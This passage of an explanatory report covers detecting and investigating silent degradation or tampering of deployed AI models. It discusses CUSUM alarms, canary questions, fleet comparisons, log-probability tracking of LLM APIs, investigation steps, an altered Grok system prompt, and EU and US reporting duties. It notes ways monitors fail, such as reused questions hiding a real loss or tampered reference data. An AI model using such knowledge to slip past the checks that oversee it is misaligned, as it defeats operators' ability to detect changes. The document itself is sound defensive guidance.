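The daily threshold detects large losses faster than the CUSUM does. Bourazas (2026) notes in the university course *Statistical Process Control* that people often run both. If each causes one false alarm a year, the factory will get nearly two. The factory can also run a second CUSUM to detect improvements, since a model that suddenly gets better may have been replaced. Limiting the two CUSUMs to one false alarm a year combined raises the delay in detecting a 1-point loss to about 17 days.

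Reducing harmless disagreements helps more than any change to the rule. If the reference runs on the same hardware and software as the live model and the disagreement rate falls to 3%, a CUSUM tuned to that rate detects a 1-point loss in about six days.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. The estimated date is the day after the total was last at zero (Bourazas), which is day 4 in the example. Investigators can then look at what happened around that date, though chance can easily shift the estimate by several days.

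Researchers have begun to use the method on machine-learning models. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies it to the share of cancers that a model found, and reports few false alarms and short delays in simulated drops. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) runs a CUSUM on estimated errors in a mobile network, where nobody supplies correct answers. It proves that, if its assumptions hold, the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the alarm level.

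Correct labels often arrive late or never. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) considers it impractical to monitor performance when labels take a long time, and describes methods that monitor the inputs or the model's predictions instead. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), these methods can flag shifts that don't affect overall performance. While labels are missing, it is better for the factory to watch for a jump in how often the live model and the reference disagree. Technicians can label the disputed reports later.

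### Why the questions have to be fresh

The calculation assumes that each day's result is independent of the last. If the factory reuses the same 500 questions, an unchanged model gives nearly the same answers every day, so a score that is high or low by chance one day will probably be so the next.

Suppose a harmless 4-bit copy happens to get six fewer of these questions right than the reference. That difference is within one standard deviation, so it isn't evidence of a real loss. But if the same questions are used every day, the difference is six each time, the total rises by 3.5 a day and the alarm sounds on day 11. With fresh questions, the next day's difference could as easily favour the copy. Reusing questions can also hide a real loss: if the copy happens to start six questions ahead, a 1-point loss still leaves it one ahead, and the alarm may never sound.

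Even partial dependence between daily results makes false alarms much more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 days on average raises one every 38 days when half of each day's deviation carries over to the next. The usual remedy is to predict each day's result from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. Using fresh questions is simpler, and an attacker can't prepare for them.

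A fixed set is still useful as a tripwire for any change in the model, like the sensitive inputs described earlier.

### Comparing servers, devices and regions

An average over a whole fleet can hide one bad server, so the factory should send the same questions to every server and compare each server's answers with the reference. The comparison needs no labels. If 39 servers disagree with the reference on about 10 of 500 questions and the fortieth disagrees on 75, staff will see the problem the same day. Comparing the servers only with one another would miss a change that reached all of them.

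If each of 40 servers has its own CUSUM and each CUSUM gives one false alarm a year, staff will get a false alarm about every nine days. Keeping the total to one a year requires a much higher alarm threshold on each server, and detecting a 1-point loss on a single server then takes about 29 days instead of 14.

With 10,000 devices, one false alarm per device per year would mean about 27 a day. Having the devices report hashes is far more practical at that scale. The manufacturer can reserve accuracy tests for groups of devices that share something an attacker could have altered, such as a programming station, a software version or an installer. Grouping by region is also useful, but the kinds of reports differ between regions, so lower accuracy in Brazil may only mean that Brazilian reports are harder. Measuring the accuracy gap between the live model and the reference within each region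 removes most of that effect.

Customers of a rented model can also monitor it cheaply for changes if the service returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities over time. On one measure of sensitivity, the method could detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues could detect removal only once half the weights were gone. An hourly check would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

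Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Endpoints at one host, Fireworks, averaged 2.2 likely changes each per year. Most of the changes were presumably ordinary maintenance, but the method is not designed to distinguish maintenance from sabotage. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned. They have since tried their text-only method, which does not need log probabilities, on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

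### What user reports add

Users run into problems that a canary set doesn't cover. After complaints that OpenAI's programming agent Codex had become worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the team had found no single large cause, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults. At least one fault remained, which a user, John Zachary Fitch, traced to a security change in a version released on 1 October and reported on 8 January 2026, 99 days later. By Fitch's account, the change altered the settings available to programs that Codex started. The fault produced no error message and appeared only in the released version, on computers set up in certain ways, so tests on a development version would have missed it.

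A complaint is most useful if the software saves the input, answer, time, server and model hash with it. Staff can then run the same input through the reference. If the reference makes the same mistake, the model may be poor at that task, but nobody has degraded it. If the reference gets the answer right several times in a row and the live model keeps getting it wrong, staff have a test case for the investigation. Staff can also track complaints per 1,000 answers with a separate CUSUM, although news coverage or a redesigned "report" button can raise that rate too.

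### Finding the cause

An alarm is a reason to look, and the first checks take only minutes. The order matters, because some steps destroy what others need.

1. Preserve the evidence. Take one affected machine out of service but leave it switched on, because a restart erases any change that exists only in memory. Copy its memory, storage and logs, hash the copies and store them where the people who run the system can't write. Save the recent inputs and answers as well. Other machines can return to the signed version in the meantime, so users don't have to wait.
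2. Hash the files and the loaded weights. If a file doesn't match the signed manifest, someone or something changed it after approval. If the files match but the weights in memory don't, suspect the loading software, a memory fault or an attack on the running machine. Read the storage from a separate computer, as when inspecting finished devices.
3. Compare configuration and software versions with the last good day. The comparison should include the system prompt, chat template, serving software, drivers and the precision of the KV cache. Start with whatever changed near the date that the CUSUM suggests.
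4. Run the reference on known-good hardware, meaning a machine that has recently given correct answers. Use the saved inputs. If the reference does well, the fault is somewhere in the live system. If it does just as badly as the live model, suspect the inputs or the labels.
5. Swap one component at a time. Put the suspect model file on the good machine, then the good file on the suspect machine, and do the same with the serving software, the settings and the graphics card.
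6. Check for changed input data. Run saved reports from before the drop through the live model. If it does as well on them as it used to and worse only on new reports, the reports have changed.

Running a fresh accuracy test after every swap in step 5 would be slow, so investigators can rerun the saved disagreements instead. Two weeks of canary questions at a 10% disagreement rate provide about 700 questions on which exactly one model was right. Investigators should first rerun these questions on the suspect machine with nothing changed, because some answers will flip by chance. If replacing the serving software then makes nearly all the answers match the reference, the original software is probably the cause.

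Swapping in both directions is useful because a loss may need two faults together, such as a new driver and a particular setting. In that case, adding either one to the good machine has no effect, but removing either one from the suspect machine eliminates the loss.

Changed inputs alone rarely trigger the paired CUSUM alarm, since harder reports usually lower both models' scores. They can trigger it when the live model is a compressed copy whose scores fall further than the other model's on the new reports. Changed inputs are a much more common cause of alarms based on complaints or on the live model's accuracy alone.

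| Cause | Files and loaded weights | Where the loss appears | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Usually match | Every machine with the same version and settings | A release or new setting shortly before; the loss goes when staff undo it |
| Faulty chip | Files match; weights in memory may not | One machine, even after a clean reload | Memory errors or resets, or nothing at all |
| Data drift (changed inputs) | Match | Wherever the new inputs arrive | The reference gets worse too; old inputs still give good results |
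| Authorised change | Match a newer signed manifest, or match the old one if only a setting changed | Everywhere the change went | A named person's approval and a dated record |
| Tampering | Match no signed manifest, or match perfectly if the attacker altered something else | Anywhere, including a single customer | Unexplained logins, missing logs, altered file dates, a loss that returns after repair |

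Investigators shouldn't conclude that tampering caused the drop just because they have ruled out the causes in the first four rows. They may have missed a bug, as OpenAI's team did with Codex.

### When intent can be established

A changed hash proves that a file changed, but not who changed it or why. A failing disk can also change a file. The size of the performance loss doesn't indicate motive either.

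In 2025, xAI's model Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. All three were of the same kind, so an outsider who saw only the model's answers could not have told which was the accident. xAI could identify it from its own records, provided they showed who made and who approved each change.

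Intent is much easier to show when a change has no plausible honest purpose. Code that runs only on one customer's requests, keeps its effect out of the logs or resets file dates is hard to explain as a mistake, as is a change that reappears in a new form each time staff remove it. A login record is weaker evidence of who made the change, because it identifies only an account and someone else may have stolen the password. In the two insider cases described earlier, the link to a person came from a computer traced during the attack and from the intern's admission.

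Staff can often establish that a change was unauthorised but not why it was made. That is enough to remove the change, close the route by which it arrived and warn the people affected. Accusing someone requires more evidence, and until staff have it, they should keep what they have found away from anyone who might be responsible.

### Repair, recall and review

The quickest repair is to restore the last signed version that passed its tests. If the devices have rollback protection, that version must be signed again under a new version number. Before restoring it, staff have to change any stolen passwords and repair the compromised computer, or the attacker can repeat the change. Afterwards, they should reset the CUSUM to zero and keep testing. If the loss continues with clean files on clean hardware, either the model was not the cause or the restored version was already bad.

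To trace affected units, the manufacturer needs a record of which image each device received, when and from which programming station. Suppose an inspection on 1 May finds only clean devices, and one on 20 May finds an altered image from a station that programs 100 devices a day. Up to 1,900 devices could be affected. Hash reports from the devices may reduce that number, but only if altered software can't forge them. Without the station's records, the manufacturer would have to check everything it had shipped since 1 May. Devices that never connect to a network will need a visit or a recall.

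Past answers may also need correcting. If the factory finds a 1-point loss after 14 days, the model has already sorted about 14,000 reports. Staff can run the saved reports through the reference model and review those where the two models disagree. At a disagreement rate of 10%, the live model will be wrong and the reference right on about 770 reports, and the reverse will be true for about 630. The loss caused only the difference, 140 errors, but staff cannot tell which ones, so they should correct all 770.

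The review should start with reports that could affect someone's safety, and routine ones that a technician has already redirected can wait. It should go back to the last time somebody verified the model, since the CUSUM only estimates when the drop began. The factory can't do the review if it didn't save the inputs.

The manufacturer should tell the model's developer and the host, because other users may have the same file. It should also tell its customers which devices and dates are affected. A useful notice includes the hashes of the good and bad files so that recipients can check their own copies.

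### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the closest European law comes to a rule about subtle degradation. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their performance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

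The factory's sorting model would probably fall outside Article 15 even then. Under the same regulation, a safety component must be meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that serve only efficiency or automation. The regulation also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that only a few articles apply to products in that section, and Article 15 isn't one of them.

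The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are already in force. They apply to companies that make hardware or software products for the EU market, so they would cover a manufacturer that sells sorting devices there but not a factory that only uses them. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents by these deadlines:

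| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

One report through a shared platform reaches both the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027, according to the *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page from Ireland's NCSC. But the reporting duties also cover older products, and according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product.

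An unexplained drop of 1.5 points is not reportable by itself. The Act, as quoted by the compliance-software vendor Sorena, counts a vulnerability as exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without permission. TechTarget explains that severe incidents include those that bring malicious code into a product. A manufacturer would be unwise to assume that an intruder's replacement of model weights on thousands of devices need not be reported. Slightly worse weights are arguably not code, but an intruder who could replace them could change what those devices do. Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain.

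The deadlines are much shorter than most investigations. The Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications as they learn more, so a first report doesn't have to name the cause. A company should decide in advance who judges whether the evidence is good enough to start the 24-hour deadline, because step 2 of the investigation could produce that evidence outside working hours.

The United States relies on guidance for this, including joint advice that the National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agencies in allied countries issued in March 2026. New Zealand's NCSC has it on its website as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It recommends testing a model at the start and periodically afterwards, checking hashes and signatures, keeping a register of approved versions and preparing an incident response plan. It also warns that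 a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. Earlier guidance from the NSA and its partners (2025) treats poisoned data and data drift as separate risks, which fits the table of causes, where tampering and changed inputs are also separate.

In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners published a list of what an inventory of an AI system should contain, including its models, datasets and suppliers. CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) notes that the list is not mandatory, but a customer can make such recommendations binding on a supplier by contract. The joint guidance advises buyers to include security requirements, audit rights and a clear division of responsibility in their contracts.
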